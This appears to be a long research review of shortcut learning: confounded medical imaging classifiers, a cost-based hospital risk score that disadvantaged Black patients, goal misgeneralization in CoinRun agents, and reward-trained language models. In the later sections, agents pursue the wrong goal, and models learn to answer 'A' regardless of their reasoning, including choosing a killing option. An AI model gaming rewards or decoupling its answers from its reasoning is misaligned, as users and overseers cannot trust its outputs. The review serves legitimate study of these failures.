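| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also hospital variables, such as scanner, department and urgency of the order | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing, so the network's apparent skill came almost entirely from these variables. Some of them are real risk factors, and a network that infers a patient's age from the image is using relevant information. But a doctor who already knows the patient's age may count it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the network's output with the patient data as though the two were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model fitted to the image and the patient data together.

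Matching the test set only reveals a shortcut, and training on balanced data might not have fixed Badgeley's network. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and summarized it in ten numbers before fitting the fracture model, which may have erased many of the fractures. They also had only 572 fracture images for training. Another group's network, which zoomed in on the hip joint at much higher resolution, kept its AUC of 0.99 after the same kind of matching, although it had fewer variables to match. The repair test could therefore have given two negative results for Badgeley's network, and the main cause would have been how it processed the images.

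### COVID-19

The most extreme confounding came from how researchers assembled data early in the pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated a typical dataset, combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from journal figures and websites, with a large set of X-rays without the disease from NIH. The people who built such datasets took only positive images from one source and only negative images from the other, which made anything that distinguished the sources a perfect predictor of the diagnosis.

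Networks trained on this dataset lost about half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The marker from the positive image multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

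The researchers expected less trouble from a second dataset, whose images all came from the Valencia region, but networks trained on it also did badly elsewhere. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, in different years. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases.

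Even some of the performance that carried over to new hospitals may have come from a shortcut, because patients' positions in the image differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease.

### Detecting shortcuts in current models

Many medical classifiers now build on a large pretrained model that turns each image into a list of numbers. These lists still contain much information about where the image came from. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested 11 such models on images of blood cells. For every model, a simple classifier was at least 99% accurate at identifying which of four scanners took an image, while its accuracy at naming the type of white blood cell ranged from 78% to 97%. *Medical foundation models converge less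 under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared which chest X-rays were given similar lists by 18 public models. Agreement between the models depended more on the source dataset and the angle of the X-ray than on the medical findings.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that the presence of scanner information does not prove that a classifier relies on it. In Bender's balanced classifiers, for example, information about the device remained in the early layers without noticeably biasing the diagnoses.

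Automatic detectors aren't conclusive either. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 12 detection methods on artificial data, and three of the methods always reported a shortcut when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms, but the weakest real shortcuts then went undetected.

### Repairing the data, and doubts about the labels

Zech and colleagues in effect carried out the first half of the repair test when they resampled the data without changing the labels, and the gap closed. They did not retrain with corrected labels, so Mount Sinai's loose labels may have contributed to the gap. Balancing the pneumonia rates cut Mount Sinai's share of the positive labels from 90% to 50%, which could have closed the gap by removing doubtful labels. But the gap was still there in the cohort with 1% pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 9% at NIH,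 where Mount Sinai supplied only a tenth of the positive labels. DeGrave and colleagues also tried changing the labels, counting the Spanish images as positive only when a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but this did not close the gap. Data confounding is therefore the best diagnosis in both studies.

Resampling is not always enough, however. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained chest X-ray classifiers on one hospital's data and then added a second hospital's. They divided patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and measured accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 settings, even though the test included that hospital. Equalizing the disease rates helped in 45 of those 47, but only 33 then did better than training on one hospital alone.

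Part of the reason is that resampling discards images. Another is that an image is a collider, a common effect of the disease and the scanner. Suppose both pneumonia and an old scanner make lungs look hazy. Even if the two are independent in the training data, they are correlated among hazy images. If the image doesn't clearly show which scanner took it, the probability that haze indicates pneumonia depends on how common old scanners are, and a new hospital may have none.

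Editing the training images avoids losing data. In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) studied a system that marks safe and dangerous places to cut during gallbladder surgery. Surgeons mostly hold their tools over the safe places, so the tools were a shortcut for identifying them. Pasting extra tools at random positions in the training images, without changing the labels, made the system's predictions an average of 4 percentage points more consistent when the tools moved.

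Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add a single disease to real chest X-rays. Existing models raised their predictions for other diseases too. Training on the edited images reduced this effect and improved AUC on outside data for five of six findings. But because each edit added only one disease, the edited images introduced a new correlation, and the retrained model tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

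The labels in these studies were adequate but far from perfect. Programs extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' written reports. Pedersen and colleagues found an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases in a widely used Spanish collection. They also inspected five NIH images that a program had marked as having no chest drain, and three had one. Errors like these make a classifier less accurate, but they favour a shortcut only if they are more common at some hospitals or for some patients.

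Even a label extracted perfectly from the report would record only what the radiologist saw in the image, and doctors also need consistent symptoms before they diagnose pneumonia. The label is close to the intended goal for a tool that flags X-rays for a radiologist to check, but it would be a proxy for a tool that decides which patients have pneumonia.

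## Hospital risk scores that predicted the wrong quantity

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use software to help choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the risk scores that one widely used commercial algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. For its care-management programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

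The algorithm's stated goal was to predict health needs, but its training label was each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and excluded race. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

### Accurate about costs, wrong about health

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely reasons for this gap, such as poor transport, competing demands from jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by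 doctors.

Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A correct forecast of $8,000 then means four conditions for a White patient and five for a Black patient. Better forecasting can't close this gap, because the forecast is already correct. Leaving out race won't close it either if other inputs, such as last year's costs, reflect the same difference in care.

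In the causal test's terms, S already differs from V in the training data. A fairly healthy patient who gets a lot of care has a higher label than a sicker patient who gets little. The cost label was misleading from the start, whereas the Pinball agent's score became misleading only after the agent discovered nudging.

This diagnosis assumes that V is health. The programmes also aim to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice for that reason. However, the programmes mainly work by preventing emergencies, and they increase other spending, such as primary care. So even a hospital that cared only about money would have reason to predict avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays).

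To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used health records from the year the algorithm was meant to predict, so a better algorithm would not achieve 46.5% in practice.

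### Changing only the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
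| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Correcting the score, which is one half of the repair test, worked. Using the health label instead of the cost label nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, and the selected patients were sicker overall. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two regression models that differed only in their label. The health label reduced the racial gap in illness at a given score by 0.47 chronic conditions.

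The manufacturer also checked the finding in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Keeping the inputs and training process the same but switching to a label that combined health and cost cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Doctors had corrected only a little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that filled the same number of places at each score level at random. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

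Nobody tested the other repair, adding more data of the same kind, but it probably would not have helped because the new patients would have come with the same misleading label. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that when a disadvantaged group's labels are even mildly biased, it may be better to leave the group out of training. A developer could also discard low-cost Black patients until spending was equal at each level of illness. That might work, but only by removing wrongly scored cases, and it would require the health data that could have supplied a better label.

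*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction between faults. It cites the cost algorithm as an example of a distorted target, and the X-ray networks of Zech and colleagues as an example of associations that do not hold in new settings.

### When extra information makes a score worse

Developers often have no better label to switch to, but they can still choose the model's inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that including every available input can be a mistake when the label has a systematic error, known as *label bias*. The usual advice is to include everything, since a model can learn to ignore useless inputs.

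Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs already in the model and Z an extra input. The simple model predicts M₁ = E[Y′ | X], the average value of the proxy given X. The complex model predicts M₂ = E[Y′ | X, Z]. The theorem is

E[(M₂ − Y)²] − E[(M₁ − Y)²] = D − 2 E[Cov(M₂, Y | X)],

where D = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)].

The left side is how much Z increases the squared error on the true outcome. D is how much Z reduces the squared error on the proxy, and it is never negative. The covariance is positive if, among people with the same X, the complex model tends to give higher predictions to those with higher true outcomes.

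If the proxy is perfect, the average covariance equals D, so the right side is −D and the extra input helps. If the average covariance is zero or negative, the right side is at least D, so the extra input worsens prediction of the true outcome at least as much as it appears to improve prediction of the proxy.

The corollary covers complex models of the form f(X) + cZ, where c is a constant. A developer should leave out Z if E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] is zero or has the opposite sign to E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]. Including Z does harm if, among otherwise similar people, Z goes with a higher proxy but a lower true outcome, or the reverse. Rearranging the theorem shows that including Z also does harm when the signs agree, if its average covariance with the true outcome is less than half its average covariance with the proxy.

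Purely random errors do not cause this problem. If the proxy equals the true outcome plus independent noise, extra inputs help as usual.

The paper's main example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for criminal behaviour. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but the police patrol one person's neighbourhood much more heavily. It takes fewer offences to build up an arrest record there, so that person has probably offended less. Past arrests are a collider, because criminal behaviour and policing both cause them. Comparing people with equal records therefore creates a negative correlation between policing and criminal behaviour, even if the two are unrelated in the whole population. Heavy policing also makes future arrests more likely, so a model that takes neighbourhood as an input will raise the score of the person from the heavily policed area when it should lower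 it.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated this with linear equations, given in full in their 2023 preprint. Every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Policing and behaviour each affect arrests with a coefficient of 0.4, and the unexplained parts of past and future behaviour have a covariance of 0.4. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the equations imply the following mean squared errors.

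| Inputs | Error on future arrests | Error on future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (predict the average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding the neighbourhood makes the model better at predicting arrests, but worse at predicting behaviour than a model with no inputs. It also ranks people less accurately, with the correlation between its predictions and future behaviour falling from 0.16 to 0.03.

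The researchers also used records of 25,918 felony arrests, but they had to simulate true offending because nobody records undetected crime. Including arrest location helped or hurt depending on how they assumed location was related to offending, and they could not tell from the arrest records which assumption was right.

The care-management data allow a better test because they include both costs and illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. Although both were trained on the same flawed label, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients, at every programme size the researchers tried.

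The likely reason is that past costs partly reflect how much care a patient tends to receive, which predicts future bills better than it predicts future illness. The researchers used an artificial version of the records, released to protect patients' privacy. They also removed 22 inputs at once, so the experiment can't show which ones were harmful. It is still good evidence that more information can make a model worse when its target is wrong.

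### Finding a wrong label

Ordinary accuracy tests miss this kind of fault because they compare the model's predictions with the same label it learned from. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues point out in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) that models for all three of Obermeyer's labels had similar predictive power, although two of the labels were biased. Their method, AEquity, uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, and estimates how much data the network needs to learn each group of patients. If that amount differs greatly between Black and White patients with the same label, the label may be selecting different kinds of patients.

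The researchers tried it on 1,024 patients from the care-management data. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, the two groups differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.4 times as much data. When the label was chronic conditions instead, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The method can also show when a developer should collect more data instead of changing the label. However, it can only compare labels that someone has already proposed, and it doesn't explain why two groups differ.

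In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposes a test that does not require the true outcome. The developer names a quantity the model should not predict, and the test checks whether the model predicts legitimate outcomes better than it predicts that quantity. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race, although failing to pass is inconclusive. A developer could apply the test to a care-management score by naming high cost as the quantity it should not predict and chronic illness as the legitimate outcome, but would first have to suspect that cost was the problem.

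Searching for individual labelling mistakes would not find the fault, because every label in the cost data could be an accurate record of a patient's bills. Such a search can work when labels are wrong. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) relabelled a fifth of the nines in a set of handwritten digits as fours, then estimated how much each training example contributed to a model's errors. Their method found almost 90% of the relabelled digits and flagged only 0.4% of the correct labels.

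### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

A model can also fail when its label accurately records the event that matters. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. One system learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

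Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that treated them as low-risk on the basis of this pattern would have denied them the care that was keeping them alive.

Suppose that 90% of asthmatic patients receive intensive care and 5% of those die, while 30% of the rest die. Suppose also that doctors choose at random which asthmatic patients receive it. Then

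P(death | asthma) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075.

If 11% of other patients die, asthma looks protective. But the hospital needs to know what would happen without intensive care:

P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)) = 0.30.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, state the general problem. Let Y be the recorded outcome, Y(0) the outcome a person would have without treatment, and T an indicator that is 1 for treated people and 0 for others. Ordinary training estimates E[Y | X], but the decision requires E[Y(0) | X]. The two can differ because earlier decisions affected the records. If T is independent of Y(0) among people with the same X, and every kind of person has some chance of going untreated, then

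E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

The developer can therefore train the model on untreated people alone.

Restricting the data counts as a data change in the repair test, and it would fix the example above by removing the wrongly scored cases. Correcting the labels of treated patients to show what would have happened without treatment would also fix it, if those outcomes were known. "Survived" is a correct record of what happened to a patient in intensive care, but it can be the wrong answer to whether that patient would have been safe at home. For the admission decision, the asthma model therefore had a specification fault that a change of data could repair. Someone who only wanted to forecast deaths under existing care would have found no fault in it.

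This repair may not be possible with real hospital records. Few asthmatic patients went without intensive care, and those who did may have been milder cases in ways the records don't show. Randomizing treatment would solve this problem, but Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical.

Another option is to remove asthma from the model. According to the feature-exclusion theorem, this can help because asthma is associated with fewer recorded deaths but would be associated with more if nobody received intensive care. However, the remaining inputs may partly reveal who has asthma, and removing it fixes only the pattern somebody noticed. The 1990s project rejected its most accurate neural networks because nobody could inspect them for similar patterns. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on 9,847 of the patients. It again predicted lower risk for patients with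 asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that the last two patterns were also effects of early or aggressive treatment.

Current language models often make the same mistake when they build prediction models. Zhang and Coston asked 11 of them to write code for problems in which past decisions had affected the outcomes. Without hints, none of the six models in the first group handled this correctly in the healthcare task, and the five newer models did so in 2% of responses. In 40% of responses, the newer models acknowledged the problem in their explanations but did not fix it in their code. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of responses across the tasks were correct.

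The care-management algorithm also involved a causal question, because hospitals wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems avoid estimating this benefit by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most. The number of chronic conditions is therefore a better proxy for benefit than cost is, but it doesn't measure benefit directly.

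### Whether to call this specification gaming

Both models fit Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming because they satisfied the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. But "gaming" suggests a system found an exploit, as the Pinball agent did. The cost model only learned to predict its label, and a person who carefully ranked patients by their expected bills would have made the same mistake.

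The difference affects how much harm further training can do. The cost model could not change anyone's bills, so once it predicted them perfectly, more training could not widen the gap between cost and need. An agent rewarded for high bills could keep widening that gap by ordering needless tests.

The hospital's cut-off involved a form of optimization because it selected the patients with the highest predicted costs. This favours patients whose costs are high for their level of illness, an effect called regressional Goodhart. In the simple calculation with normally distributed errors, the error was unrelated to anything else about a case, but here it depended on race, so the patients who lost places were disproportionately Black. "Specification fault" describes this accurately without implying that the model searched for a loophole.

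## Agents and language models trained on a correct reward that a shortcut also earned

The hospital networks and the cost model only made predictions. A system that takes actions can also fail by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, even when its reward is correct. The standard example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents usually ran past it to the end.

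The designers wanted the agents to reach the coin and rewarded them for reaching it, so S matched V, but running right earned the same reward in training. The levels varied in many other ways, which taught the agents to handle unfamiliar obstacles but not to look for the coin.

### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the same reward but put the coin in a random place in some levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied how far the coin could move. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed.

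The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of whether it has learned to pursue them, because an agent that runs right will reach many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the end of the level, and it collected 59.13% of coins when they were placed randomly. A program that picked at random between three ways of moving right did almost as well, collecting 55.50%.

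The test covered 50,000 levels, so the gap of 3.63 points is too large to be chance. The gap probably arose because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, and so survived to hit more coins. In one level the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

Making the coin invisible is a better control, because the agent keeps all its other skills. In Shah and colleagues' replication, hiding the coin barely changed the agent's reward. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than one that could not see it, so their agent may have been slightly drawn to coins.

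### A wrong goal or a lost skill

An agent that fails in a new setting may have kept its skills or lost them, and Shah and colleagues show both outcomes in one agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training a partner bot often showed it the right order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles well, but it followed the partner and was penalised repeatedly. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the rewards it had just received. Nobody had designed the agent to show this failure.

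Langosco and colleagues propose a way to distinguish the two outcomes using only behaviour. They compare how well an agent's path is explained by the agent heading for a particular place and by it following a fixed rule that turns what it sees into a move. In a simple grid, a path that led efficiently to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for the path of a policy that had memorized one route and wandered when it started elsewhere. The calculation requires a list of every goal the agent might have, which is impractical outside small grids.

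In CoinRun, running right always led to the coin during training, but an agent can also learn a shortcut that matches the goal imperfectly. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields earned no reward but protected it from the monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was sensible. In 200-step episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not do this.

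Langosco and colleagues found something similar in a maze where an agent earned reward for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, but when they were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. The researchers suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because the agent encountered keys more often than rewards.

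### Which shortcut an agent learns

Two parts of the same agent can learn different rules from the same reward. The CoinRun agents had a *critic*, which estimates future reward, and an *actor*, which chooses the moves and learns from the critic's estimates. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. If the actor had agreed with the critic, it would have stopped at the wall.

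Sometimes it isn't clear which rule the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines and a success if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both goals.

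Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, with either one goal or two in succession. They offered each agent every possible pair from 24 objects and recorded which it reached first. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of its pairs predicted which object it chose more often in about 90% of the clear cases among the remaining pairs.

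Agents mostly followed shape rather than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. The yellow gem suggests the opposite, so the preference for shape is probably not general. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses still went for blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature and the agent learned much less about the new feature.

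Brown and Young summarize these effects in a model with ten variables, one for each colour and shape. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on a goal g, the value of another object o is

value(o) = value(g) × (o · Mg) / (g · Mg),

where g and o list which features each object has, and the matrix M records how similar the network treats each pair of features as being. With the fitted M, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value and a red ring about 25%.

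The researchers fitted the model to 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects present. It correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 88% of clear cases, compared with 87% for a version that ignored the order of the training stages and 77% for a version that considered only the last stage. The mazes were small, and the researchers trained each agent only once, so the numbers may not carry over to other systems. But they are good evidence that an agent's choice among equally rewarded rules can depend on its whole training history.

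### When the revealing cases are rare

A few misplaced coins were enough in CoinRun, but other tasks need more. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent that perfectly follows the shortcut can lose reward there. Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and an agent following the shortcut earns 0 on those and the maximum of 1 on the others. Its average reward is 0.99. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so it may well produce this one. If every level is distinguishing once the agent is in use, its average reward falls to 0.

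The researchers prove a general version of this. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin by which training may miss the optimum, some policy that training would accept follows the shortcut completely. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this policy.

Their proposed solution is to train for the worst case instead of the average. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward the agent gets. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy π that solves

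min over π of max over levels θ of [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)],

where V(π, θ) is the policy's expected reward on level θ and V*(θ) is the highest that any policy could expect there. In practice, an adversary keeps choosing levels with high regret and the agent trains on them. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin is out of place, so the adversary chooses those levels more often.

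If the agent can tell which level it is in, an ideal policy has zero regret on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any level and on average over any mix of levels, including any mix it encounters later.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games. Agents given ordinary training on randomly drawn levels learned the shortcut in two of the games unless at least about 10% of levels were distinguishing, and in the third unless at least about 1% were. In a game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most powerful adversary worked in all three games with only one distinguishing level in 100,000, but it was given an exact calculation of the best achievable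 reward. Without that calculation, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. It then had to estimate the best achievable reward from the highest reward seen so far, and the estimate was often too low because agents rarely did well on the distinguishing levels.

The method also needs distinguishing levels to train on and a correct reward in those levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without rewards in the new levels. Their agent used images from 50 levels with moved coins to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for collecting the coin. A person then picked the right one. After this one choice, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% when it pursued an average of the two candidates. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to examine.

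### Maths problems whose answer was always A

Language models can learn the same kind of shortcut. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, with ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Asking a question first was correct in every example. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model still produced the question "What's 6?" before answering.

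Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced a shortcut of this kind with reinforcement learning. They turned GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, into multiple-choice questions with three plausible wrong answers each. They trained models on two versions of 1,266 questions that differed only in the order of the options. One version shuffled the options, and the other always put the correct answer at A. In both versions, a response earned reward for using the required format and for choosing the correct option, so every reward was correct. The reasoning before the answer earned nothing.

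The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options. After training on questions whose correct answer was always A, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy had fallen from 0.82 to 0.31, and the share of questions on which it chose A had risen from 0.26 to 0.94. Choosing A every time would give an accuracy of about 0.25. The small test makes the 0.31 imprecise, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, but the 51-point drop is far larger than that.

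The model's written reasoning often reached the right number even when it chose the wrong option, so its wrong answers don't show that it had forgotten its maths. In one problem, a 3-billion-parameter model worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, but it answered A when the option for 2 was D. The table gives the share of all test questions on which a program found the correct number in the reasoning but the model chose the wrong option. The last column is for models trained for 200 more steps on shuffled options.

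| Model | Trained on shuffled options | Trained with answer always A | After 200 further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 19.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 1.2% |

These figures are conservative. When Mishra and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning, it flagged the mismatch in 66% of the 3-billion-parameter model's responses. But the judge may overcount mismatches, since it also flagged 11% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses after training on shuffled options, compared with 0.2% by the numeric check.

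The larger Qwen models mostly resisted the shortcut and kept their high accuracy. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B collapsed despite being larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

In some models the habit spread to questions unlike the training data. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 77% of 50 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 27% after training on shuffled options. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people (A) and earning it through honest work (B), it chose killing in 84% of 50 samples. It never chose killing when the options were swapped, so it was following the position rather than a preference for killing. This was a single prompt, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

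After the 200 steps of further training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's mismatches disappeared, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A. In two of its three training runs, the smaller model also still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions. Some models recovered on maths but kept choosing A on other questions, so a developer who checked only a retrained model's maths accuracy could miss the problem.

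### How training comes to favour one rule

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give a simple model of how reinforcement learning chooses between rules. Suppose a system follows one of several fixed rules at random. Rule i has a strength ηᵢ, and the system uses it with probability wᵢ, which is e^ηᵢ divided by the sum of these terms for all the rules. If rule i earns an average reward of rᵢ and the whole system averages r̄, then training changes the strength at a rate of

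dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Rules that earn less than the best rule eventually die out. If two rules earn the same top reward, the one that starts out more common grows faster, since its wᵢ is larger, and its lead keeps increasing.

For the option-A questions, suppose a model starts by solving the problem 10% of the time, choosing A without trying to solve it 20% of the time, and guessing the rest of the time. In training, solving and choosing A both earn full reward, and guessing earns a quarter of it. The equation then gives the following stages of training.

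| Solves | Always A | Guesses | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 48% | 33% |
| 17% | 50% | 33% | 75% | 38% |
| 15% | 75% | 10% | 92% | 36% |
| 10% | 87% | 3% | 98% | 33% |
| 4% | 96% | 0% | 100% | 28% |

Accuracy on shuffled options rises slightly at first and then falls, while training accuracy improves throughout. If the starting shares of solving and choosing A were swapped, solving would become the dominant strategy.

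However, real models make mistakes. A language model that solves 80% of problems correctly earns an average reward of 0.8 by solving and 1 by choosing A, so in this model of training the shortcut eventually takes over, whatever the starting shares. That could explain why a competent model like Llama 3.1-8B collapsed. The larger Qwen models may have made too few mistakes for the shortcut to take over before training ended, but nobody has tested this explanation.

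Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small model to imitate two characters, so that it roughly consisted of fixed rules, as real networks don't. Alice answers questions that carry one label and refuses those that carry another, while Bob does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions with the label Alice answers raised accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on the same questions with Bob's label fell from 0.40 to 0. The researchers had planted both characters, so the experiment shows that training can select between existing rules, but not how often such rules arise naturally.

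### Applying the repair test

Both CoinRun and the option-A experiment include the half of the repair test that changes the data and keeps the reward. Langosco and colleagues moved some of the coins, Mishra and colleagues shuffled the options, and the failure mostly disappeared in both cases. The other half, correcting the reward, needs no new experiment because every coin and every correct letter had already earned the right reward. Both failures therefore came from confounded data.

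The 200 further steps are only a partial version of the repair, because they started from a model that had already learned the shortcut. The models trained on shuffled options from the start rarely showed the mismatch. Brown and Young found that early goals persist, which suggests why adding good data later may help less.

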